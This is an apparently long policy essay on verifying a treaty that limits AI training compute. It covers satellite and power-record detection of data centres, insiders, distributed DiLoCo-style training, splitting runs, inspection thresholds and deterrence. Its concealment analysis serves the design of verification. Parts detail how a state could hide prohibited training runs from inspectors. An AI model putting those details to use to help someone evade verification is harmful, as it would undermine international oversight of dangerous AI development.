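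| Electricity records | The power company's cooperation | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of these, if the state conceals the site | As above | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The sharp drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from cooling. A site with 10,000 fits into about 2,000 square metres but has to shed 10 MW of heat, typically through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers are rare on buildings of that size. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the data centre fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

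Electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared data centres because AI chips draw power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady 10 MW load gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't show what the power is for.

The evidence behind the 10,000 mark is thin. It comes from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four of the smaller ones available, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so we know little about whether the software could find a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would fall in that range.

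A test on known buildings is also easier than a search of a whole country. If a country has 100,000 buildings of a plausible size, software that finds every data centre but wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would give analysts about 1,000 false leads. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and better suited to monitoring known sites.

Correctly identifying a building as a data centre may not reveal whether it holds undeclared AI chips. Estimates cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Many of them do ordinary computing. A state could put undeclared AI chips in one of these, and satellite images would show only a data centre that was already known.

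Koopmanschap and Barten judge that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult even with active concealment, but that nobody can rule it out with full confidence. They also say that concealment has been studied too little, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the open literature suggests.

Scher and Thiergart had already concluded that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, if it had the chips. This fits with Koopmanschap and Barten's expectation that all three methods would fail against a concealed site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, since the methods would presumably also fail against a smaller one. One 5,000-chip cluster running at 40% of top speed could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about two months. Several could also share a larger training run.

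### How an outside survey finds and measures sites

The best public test of these methods is Epoch AI's survey of AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI says the survey includes 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Coverage has grown quickly since 2025, when *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's capacity, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten used in their study. By September 2026, *AI data centers* reported 86 sites and 44%.

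The researchers usually learn a site's name and rough location from news reports, company announcements, databases and social media, then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio, they came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

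Next they estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, because cooling is often visible when power figures are missing, as Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, which indicates how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

Power for computing = heat removed per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

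The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers divide the result by the power one chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, to get the number of chips. To choose the chip type, they look at what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Permits provide an independent check. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the number of generators, their capacity and the planned buildings. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether a site is operating, as can ordinary satellite images. Epoch AI judged one of the Huawei buildings in Inner Mongolia to be running, partly because coloured smears on its cooling fans in the satellite image suggested that they were turning.

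Epoch AI's estimates have been close to reference figures where it could check them. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. In other checks, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

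At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Small sites are also easy to miss, and Epoch AI warns that those below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

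For a treaty, the main problem with the survey is that hardly any of the owners it covers are trying to hide their data centres. Companies announce them to attract customers and investors, and local governments publish the permits. A state with a secret site would do neither, so analysts would lose the leads that start most of Epoch AI's searches. The survey's 46% coverage is therefore not the chance of finding a hidden site. The researchers concentrate on the largest and newest data centres, so the 54% of capacity outside the survey isn't evidence of hidden sites either.

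A systematic search of satellite images could replace some of these leads. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS. At the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million, and the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to show cooling equipment. It would make more sense to look for newly cleared land in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which show details down to about ten metres, and then buy sharper images of suspicious places. Governments that have their own satellites could use those instead.

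Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared images, arguing that the heat from AI chips is difficult to mask even when the building is hidden. But heat alone doesn't distinguish AI chips from factory machines, and they acknowledge that a state could release the heat into a large body of water. The historical precedent they cite is the IAEA, which uses satellite images more modestly, to check what governments have declared and to plan its inspections. It still relies on inspectors to find out what is inside a building.

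### Underground, underwater or in an ordinary factory

A data centre moved underground is hidden from view, but it still needs power and gives off heat. Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in 17 minutes. Excavation also produces rock and traffic, though a state could pass this off as mining or civil engineering. Seismic sensors can detect vibration from the cooling equipment, but they have to be close to the site, so they are much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching. Koopmanschap and Barten add that damping could suppress the signal.

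A state could also generate its own electricity, which keeps the site out of the power company's records. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and think it feasible for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts covertly. But generators can draw attention. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre, although its permits covered only 15. The company removed the extra turbines after public complaints. A secret plant on a military base would face no such complaints, and private power plants will look less unusual as more companies build them.

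Underwater data centres have attracted interest because seawater solves the cooling problem. In September 2026 Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use them for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Engineers fix many such faults by hand, for example by cleaning a glass fibre or unplugging a part and plugging it back in, but they couldn't do this inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

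Microsoft kept a capsule with 864 servers off the coast of Orkney for two years, and less than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. This result may not hold for a large AI cluster, because the capsule had no AI chips and drew only 240 kilowatts. Optical connections also often fail in such clusters, and a sealed, nitrogen-filled capsule does little to prevent this. A state could install many spare chips and connections and route work around the broken ones, but this would take a lot of money and time.

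Construction is the other main obstacle, and the stage at which outsiders are most likely to notice the project. The cluster would need perhaps 75 to 100 pressure-resistant capsules, each at least as powerful as any known to have run underwater. About 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and their shipyards are visible from space. Roughly 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs. Analysts can follow these ships by their radio transponders, and radar satellites can detect a ship that has switched its transponder off.

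Once the capsules were running, they would be much harder to detect. Ordinary cameras and radar can't detect them at the depths of existing sites, and currents usually disperse the heat before it is measurable at the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would generally have to be inside the state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at similar frequencies. Repeated maintenance visits would probably reveal the site sooner. A treaty could also allow regular seabed surveys, and refusing them would arouse suspicion.

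Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites would be easier to run than underwater ones, and that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still. The equipment could arrive in normal deliveries, and staff coming and going would attract no attention. They studied only the underwater option in detail, so the comparison is a judgement, but it seems right. A factory that already uses a lot of electricity would provide cover for the building, the power use and the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with electricity records because the two are independent. That is true if a state has disguised only its building, but both methods could fail together if the chips are inside a working smelter.

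### Insiders, interviews and intelligence agencies

Someone who works at a hidden site can tell a verifier that it contains AI chips and what they are doing, which satellites cannot show. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. All three have precedents and need little new technology, so governments could use them while better monitoring equipment is still in development. But nobody knows how effective they would be.

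| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, and close to ready for use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other can reveal a lie | Well-prepared staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Needs no permission from the other state | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

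Wasil and colleagues take the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for a whistleblower programme. The Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of penalties, the same share that the Senate's chip-smuggling bill would pay. Three people who exposed the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement. They could collect their reward at home, protected by their own courts. An engineer who reports a secret government data centre has no such protection, so a treaty programme would probably have to offer to resettle the engineer's whole family abroad. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a determined state might prevent staff from contacting the verifier.

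To get around this, they suggest regular in-person interviews with employees, so that talking to an inspector wouldn't single anyone out. But it is hard to choose whom to interview when the site itself is unknown. The most useful people may be those with skills the project would need, such as chip engineers, data-centre technicians and leading AI researchers. Scher and Thiergart include employment monitoring among their methods. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had become secret.

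Intelligence agencies can recruit spies, break into computers and intercept messages without anyone's consent, but they often can't show how they know what they know. If the United States relied on one source to accuse China of running a secret data centre, publishing the details might get that person killed, while withholding them would make the accusation easy to deny. Intelligence may therefore be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

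### What hidden nuclear plants suggest about large workforces

Past nuclear programmes only partly support the common argument that a big secret project needs so many staff that somebody will soon talk. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly named Natanz, where Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant inside a mountain near Qom, which American officials said they had watched for several years. Both plants were exposed before they were enriching uranium on a large scale, which was early enough to matter.

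States have hidden very large projects before. Until the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme with thousands of staff while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq's defeat, with help from a defector. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Soviet spies infiltrated it, but Germany and Japan never learned its purpose, and most of its workers didn't know it either.

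The closest parallel to a hidden data centre is the modern enrichment hall that North Korea showed visiting American scientists at Yongbyon in November 2010. Analysts had studied the site in satellite images for years, but the hall was inside an existing building and no public analysis had identified it. Any list of such cases is biased because it leaves out the sites that nobody has found.

A simple calculation shows what the argument about staff requires. Suppose n people know that a site breaks the treaty, and each has an independent chance p of telling the verifier in a given year. The chance that at least one does so within t years is

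1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If p is one in 1,000, an assumed figure, the results are as follows.

| People who know | One month | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 5% | 10% |
| 500 | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Having more people involved makes a leak more likely only if they understand that the site is illegal. Builders and electricians could believe they were working on one of the many legal data centres. Technicians could replace broken parts without knowing what the chips were training, and the researchers could work in another city. People's chances of talking also aren't independent, because a state that frightens its staff, or selects them for loyalty, makes them all less willing to talk. Iraq kept its secret even though thousands of people were involved, so the chance that any one person talks can be far below one in 1,000.

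A verifier has less time to find a secret data centre than a secret enrichment plant. Iran's enrichment plants took years to build and would have needed more time to produce enough material for a bomb. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents can finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, so the verifier's best chance of learning about it is during construction, which takes a year or more. If 5,000 chips are installed in an existing factory, there may be hardly any construction to notice and only a few dozen people who know.

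## Training spread out, split up or made smaller

A state doesn't have to fit a whole training run into one hidden building. It can spread the run over several small sites, use chips that inspectors don't count, or describe the work as something else. Better algorithms also keep shrinking the run it needs. So even if the verifier can trust the chips' records and knows every large site, some prohibited runs will fall below the detection floor. A simple formula shows what sets the floor:

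largest run a state can hide = N × t × η × 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

N is the number of H100-equivalents the state can use unnoticed, and t is the number of days it can keep them running. η is the share of the computing left after losses from spreading the run out. The last number is the amount of computing an H100 does in a day at 40% of top speed.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, or about 16,000 H100s for six months. Four sites of 5,000 chips each would be much harder to find than one large site. Together they would have 4,000 more chips than the run needs, so the state could lose a fifth of its computing power to the distance between sites and still finish in six months.

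The state could also take longer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a study from MIRI, uses a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A developer whose training run would take longer than T years would do better to start later, with better chips, better algorithms and more money. At today's rates T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty the rates would be 6%, 50% and 3%, which makes T about two years. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore makes slow cheating more worthwhile. Over two years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 3,900 H100s, which would fit in one of the four sites, though insiders would have more time to reveal the project.

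### Why training normally stays in one place

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, they exchange and average their proposed changes to the weights so the copies stay identical. For a model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, every group must send about 144 gigabytes per step. At an upload speed of 110 megabits a second, sending that much takes nearly three hours, and 100,000 steps would take 33 years.

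Google researchers introduced the main alternative, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others, then sends out the total change in its weights. The system averages the changes from all the sites and uses the average to update the shared model, and each site resumes training from the updated model. If H is 30, the sites exchange data one-thirtieth as often as they would if they did so after every step.

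Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, at low precision, and carried the rest over to the next round. This made each message about 146 times smaller. With H at 30, total traffic fell more than 4,000-fold.

Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also removes most of the waiting. A central computer combines the updates that have arrived and lets slow or broken sites catch up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, this method kept 88% of the computing power doing useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop failed chips. Google designed it for reliability, but it would also let a secret run continue after losing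 a site to a power cut or an inspection.

### The largest runs so far

Rahman names Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Its contributors, who could join and leave freely, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

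| Run | Weights | Training compute | Where it ran | Reported loss from spreading it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Up to 20 groups of at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, over ordinary internet | 5.5% of the time spent on communication |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer cards | Training error close to that of a centralised run |
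| Google's test | 12 billion | Not given | Four regions of the United States, with links of 2–5 gigabits a second | Little or none in Google's benchmark tests |
| Three supercomputers | Small | Not given | Three research centres | 6% communication overhead, and clearly worse predictions |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text and the quality of the data also differed.

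*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google, makes a cleaner comparison. It reports an average benchmark score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits a second to 0.84. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports results less encouraging for a violator. Its run across three supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralised run (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The run was a small proof of concept, meant mainly to use scattered allocations of computer time.

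These results make a spread-out run of 10²⁵ FLOP plausible, but a run of 10²⁶ would require a much larger extrapolation. A government could make such a run easier by connecting its sites with its own fibre instead of the ordinary internet. Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Sevilla and Troynikov judged it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre for a single run.

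### What it costs to use very small sites

Rahman modelled a violator under much tighter conditions, with 100-megabit internet connections and no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site. The limit of 16 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² and keep any group of chips above that 16-chip limit in monitored facilities.

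The model multiplies several losses together to get η. The loss is 2–10% from exchanging updates less often and about 1% from compression. The biggest loss comes from averaging many copies that have drifted apart after learning from different data. This alone can leave as little as 15% of the computing effective, though the loss is smaller for larger models.

| Size of run | Sites | Chips | η | Hardware cost | Centralised run of equal quality |
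|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200s | 37% | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column is lower for the larger runs because a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model, so the violator trains a model that is too small on too much data. Rahman thinks this somewhat overstates the harm, since developers often do the same on purpose to make a model cheaper to use.

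The bottom row is expensive even for a government. One building with about 2,000 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed, could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in the same two years. A state that can hide 5,000 chips at a time has no reason to use thousands of tiny sites. In Rahman's model, η is 80% for two sites and 60% for seven. Four sites of 5,000 chips each would finish the run in six to eight months if their η fell in that range.

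These figures rest on experiments with at most 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion weights, and Rahman extrapolates to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B later did better than several of Rahman's modelling assumptions. Rahman is confident that such runs can exceed the legal thresholds, but not about the exact figures above 10²⁶.

Limiting internet speeds to 10 megabits a second would make cheating more expensive, raising the hardware cost of the 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But nobody could realistically impose such a limit on a whole country, and a state would ignore it on its own lines. Watching for suspicious traffic isn't promising either, because each site would send under 40 megabits a second, less than an average American home connection can upload, and the data would be encrypted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier run,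 INTELLECT-1, whose sites exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

Rahman instead recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, inspecting at short notice and adding a memory limit alongside the limit of 16 H100s. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s, would have to be registered. The memory limit would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. More sites would also need more staff, who might reveal the run. But Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as weak against a state, and the other three measures as only moderately effective against one.

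A limit on unregistered clusters is still useful against a state with a few hidden sites of 5,000 chips. An inspector who found one of these sites wouldn't have to prove what the chips had been doing, because the unregistered cluster would itself be a violation.

### Gaming cards and older chips

Older AI chips are well suited to this kind of cheating. An A100 has about a third of the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic but the same amount of memory, so 50 A100s stay under the 16-H100 limit while providing 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Each A100 costs about $7,000. The main drawback is that the cheater needs three times as many chips, and more or larger sites to house them.

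Epoch AI's figures imply that nearly 7 million H100-equivalents were sold before 2025. If one state had them all, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten hours. Many are in known data centres, but none has the security features that treaty designers want, and most of those features cannot be added later. Violators can also mix old chips with new ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips without making the model worse, although the slowest ran 18% behind the fastest. A state could therefore use a few thousand old, unregistered chips to enlarge a declared run.

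Consumer graphics cards are a weaker option. *Agora* (2026) describes training Pluralis-8B on 330 contributors' machines in 40 days. On average, each machine did about one-eighteenth of the work of an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. That figure probably understates what the cards can do, since contributors came and went. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,800 machines for six months, and a run of 10²⁶ would take 280,000. If each machine drew 300 watts, the larger group would use 84 megawatts, not counting cooling.

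Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, so a government could buy or borrow 280,000. It's unclear how much of the total stock is fit for training. The cards used to be a minor concern because they lack fast connections to one another, but low-communication training makes those connections less important. Scher and Thiergart note that American export controls already treat some chips as AI chips and exclude others. A treaty that copied this approach could miss a warehouse full of gaming cards. Rahman's memory limit would miss it too, because it doesn't count the type of memory those cards use. A limit on any cluster's total computing power would cover the warehouse without affecting ordinary households. It wouldn't catch thousands of cards spread over separate buildings, so the detection floor for consumer hardware probably can't go much below 10²⁴ FLOP.

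### Calling a run something else

A state can also misreport the work done on declared chips. The simplest way is to report one long run as several short ones. Seeded starting weights prevent a state from passing off a half-trained model as a fresh start, but it could still openly declare each stage as further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, but ten permitted stages could add up to 10²⁴. To close this gap, the treaty would have to count all the compute behind a model's weights, including earlier stages and other models merged into it.

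With low-communication training, a state could more convincingly declare ten linked sites as ten small, unrelated runs, because each site trains its own copy of the model between exchanges. If the chips' snapshots are genuine, the training transcripts should expose the link, because at each exchange a site's weights change in a way that its own data can't explain. A test for sudden jumps between checkpoints might detect these changes, but researchers still need to try it on a DiLoCo run, since a state could exchange updates often to keep each jump small.

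A state could also rent chips from several cloud companies, so that no company sees enough of the run to report it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Companies would have to share customer records to detect a run split this way. Under a treaty, companies in other countries would have to share them too, and they may not want to give a foreign inspector their customers' names.

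Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from ordinary use. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, much as a chatbot generates answers for customers, and a smaller part goes into adjusting the weights. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a state that generates the attempts on declared chips, which are supposedly serving customers, and updates the model at a hidden site. If 5% of the chips were hidden, each could use the output of 19 declared ones, so the state could do a much larger training run than its hidden chips alone would allow.

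Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data quickly, but each group's outside link would be fast enough only for text. This works well against the first phase of training, which needs large exchanges of data, but less well against reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks are mostly text. The essay therefore proposes three stricter checks and argues that any one of them would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms.

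| Check | Required standard | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Account for the declared chips' computing or memory | More than 95% explained by declared work | Power meters could leave 5.9% of capacity unexplained even under the strictest conditions tested |
| Wipe the chips' memory | Every few minutes | Filling a pod's fast memory takes tens of minutes |
| Recompute outputs | Less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden data | The essay puts current prototypes at about 1% |

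Recomputation looks the most promising. If the verifier can reproduce outputs exactly, about 30,000 random checks without a failure would meet the standard with 95% confidence. Wiping memory as often as required looks unrealistic. In a later note, the author was more optimistic about recomputation and about checking memory, and expected prototypes within months. The essay also warns that developers with enough time, or with AI systems that can design algorithms, might find ways to train with far less communication.

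### When the same ability needs less compute

A limit on training compute gets weaker every year because better algorithms and data produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Rahman uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms for the first phase of training become three times as efficient each year. Rahman assumes 1.5 times under a strict treaty, because Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. They warn that AI systems able to do such research could speed progress up sharply. The last row of the table uses a hypothetical rate for that case.

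| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | H100s needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,800 |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 |

At rates between the first two, a developer under a fixed limit could do in two years what takes 2.25 to 9 times the limit today. At the higher rate, a violator who now needs four sites of 5,000 chips would need one site of 1,800. Work done after the first phase of training would add further gains. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP shows how quickly such a limit can become strict or lenient. When they wrote in 2025, the strong Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken only about four times that much computation.

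The obvious remedy is to lower the limit on a schedule, for example to a third of its previous value every year. This would keep the permitted abilities roughly constant as algorithms improved, let developers plan ahead, and spare the parties a new negotiation after each improvement. Without a schedule, a government that benefited from the weaker limit could refuse to change it.

But nobody knows in advance how fast the limits should fall. Lowering them too fast would ban harmless models, and lowering them too slowly would give false comfort. Lower limits also affect more universities and small companies.

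The number of inspections needed is a more serious objection. If the stock of chips kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and the limit fell from 10²⁶ FLOP to a ninth of that, random sampling would require about 1.5 million inspections a year by mid-2028, up from 24,000 in mid-2026. A treaty could reduce that number by slowing chip production, but inspectors would still have to find small hidden sites.

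Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the limits after the agreement takes effect, which seems better than a rigid schedule. The limit could fall every year unless a joint technical panel found that algorithms had improved more slowly than expected. The panel would also have to estimate the smallest training run the verifier could detect each time. If that were 10²⁵ FLOP, lowering the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would restrict honest developers without making a secret run any riskier. Restrictions on algorithm research could let the limit fall more slowly, but inspectors would have to enforce them mainly through interviews and whistleblowers, because counting chips can't reveal a new training method.

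## What happens after a suspicious finding

A state deciding whether to cheat will consider how likely inspectors are to catch it and what happens if they do. Much depends on how fast the other side can respond. A state can copy a finished model onto a drive and hide it, so if inspectors take a year to prove a violation, the state may already have the model it wanted.

### When cheating pays

A covert adversary follows the rules if

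chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Suppose the chance of detection is 90%, and being caught would cost the state 100 units, mostly in lost trade. The expected penalty is then 90. If the prohibited model would bring commercial benefits worth 50 units, cheating isn't worthwhile. If it would bring a military lead worth 1,000, cheating is worthwhile even when detection always comes early enough to stop the run. The state still has a 10% chance of escaping detection, so its expected gain is 100, which exceeds the expected penalty.

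The table shows how high the chance of detection has to be before the state is better off complying.

| Value of the model to the state | If detection stops the run | If detection comes after the run |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 units | 91% | No chance is high enough |

A government may think that cheating would give it a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could let one state dominate all the others. No trade penalty would outweigh that. Being caught would also matter less, because a dominant state could ignore anyone who tried to punish it. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would threaten its owner too, so cheating would gain nothing. Deterrence would be much easier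 if both governments believed this, but a government that cheats presumably doesn't.

Fear can also lead a state to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by two rival countries. Even when the pause would benefit both, a race remains a stable outcome because a country that pauses alone is exposed to the other's progress.

### Fifteen false alarms a year

Honest owners will sometimes fail inspections, for example because a chip was damaged in transit or a technician lost a file. In the earlier example, catching runs of 10²⁶ FLOP took about 15,000 inspections a year. If one in 1,000 inspections of honest owners raises a false alarm (an assumed rate, since nobody has run such inspections), there will be about 15 false alarms a year even when nobody is cheating.

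In a month with a prohibited run, the same inspections would find on average 2.3 chips that took part in it. If such a run happened in one month out of 100, only about one alarm in 55 would be genuine. A verifier who treated every alarm as a violation would wreck the agreement within months, but one who put every alarm down to a malfunction would let cheats explain away real violations.

A second test with the same false-positive rate would cut false alarms from 15 a year to one every 67 years, provided its errors were independent of the first test's. If it also missed one in ten of the chips used in the run, the chance of catching the run would fall only from 90% to 87%. But a firmware bug that corrupts the logs could make a chip fail both tests, so the second test should use different equipment and preferably different evidence, such as the site's power records.

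Inspectors can also examine the chips next to the suspicious one, because chips in a large training run tend to sit together, whereas random faults are scattered. If the first alarm was a random fault and inspectors check 20 neighbouring chips, there is about a 2% chance that any of them will also raise an alarm. If the chips were all part of a prohibited run, nearly all 20 should raise one.

Even a confirmed mismatch doesn't show whether a faulty supplier, a company acting alone or the government caused it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty makes each state responsible for preventing banned research in its territory, and a similar rule for training runs would stop a government from blaming a company it controls. The verifier still has to be sure that a violation took place. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of ambiguous evidence about weapons that turned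 out not to exist. A trial period would let both sides learn what ordinary faults look like before findings led to penalties.

### From a question to a finding

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious responses to ambiguous evidence. Scher and colleagues' draft adds deadlines and a procedure for challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site). The combined process might look like this.

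| Step | What happens | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The accused state explains the anomaly | 36 hours to acknowledge the question, 5 days to answer it |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors sample more chips and interview more staff at the suspect site | Expensive for both sides |
| Wider disclosure | Tests reveal more than "passed" or "failed", and people examine the records | May expose code or data |
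| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a suspected site | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year in each country |
| Precautionary pause | The state turns off some or all of its declared clusters | Lost business, and no effect on hidden chips |
| Finding of violation | The treaty's governing council decides on penalties | Depends on the council's members |

Most alarms should be resolved at the first or second step. Baker and colleagues point out that the expense of a focused investigation gives owners a reason to keep good records. They also recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Arms-control specialists have found such commissions useful for settling misunderstandings before they become public disputes.

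Wider disclosure can happen in stages. The prover's own employees could examine the records first, and foreign inspectors would read the code only if doubts remained. Even a few kilobytes of extra output could reveal an algorithm, though stealing a large model would require far more output.

A pause gives the verifier more time but quickly becomes expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, turning off the 38,600 chips in the earlier example for a week would cost about $13 million. Turning off all of China's estimated 2.7 million H100-equivalents for a week would cost about $900 million.

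A more basic problem with challenge inspections is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the governing council must approve these inspections by consensus, and those two countries are its first members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the procedure, handles this better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A council of two can't use that rule, but the treaty could give each side a fixed number of inspections that the other can't veto.

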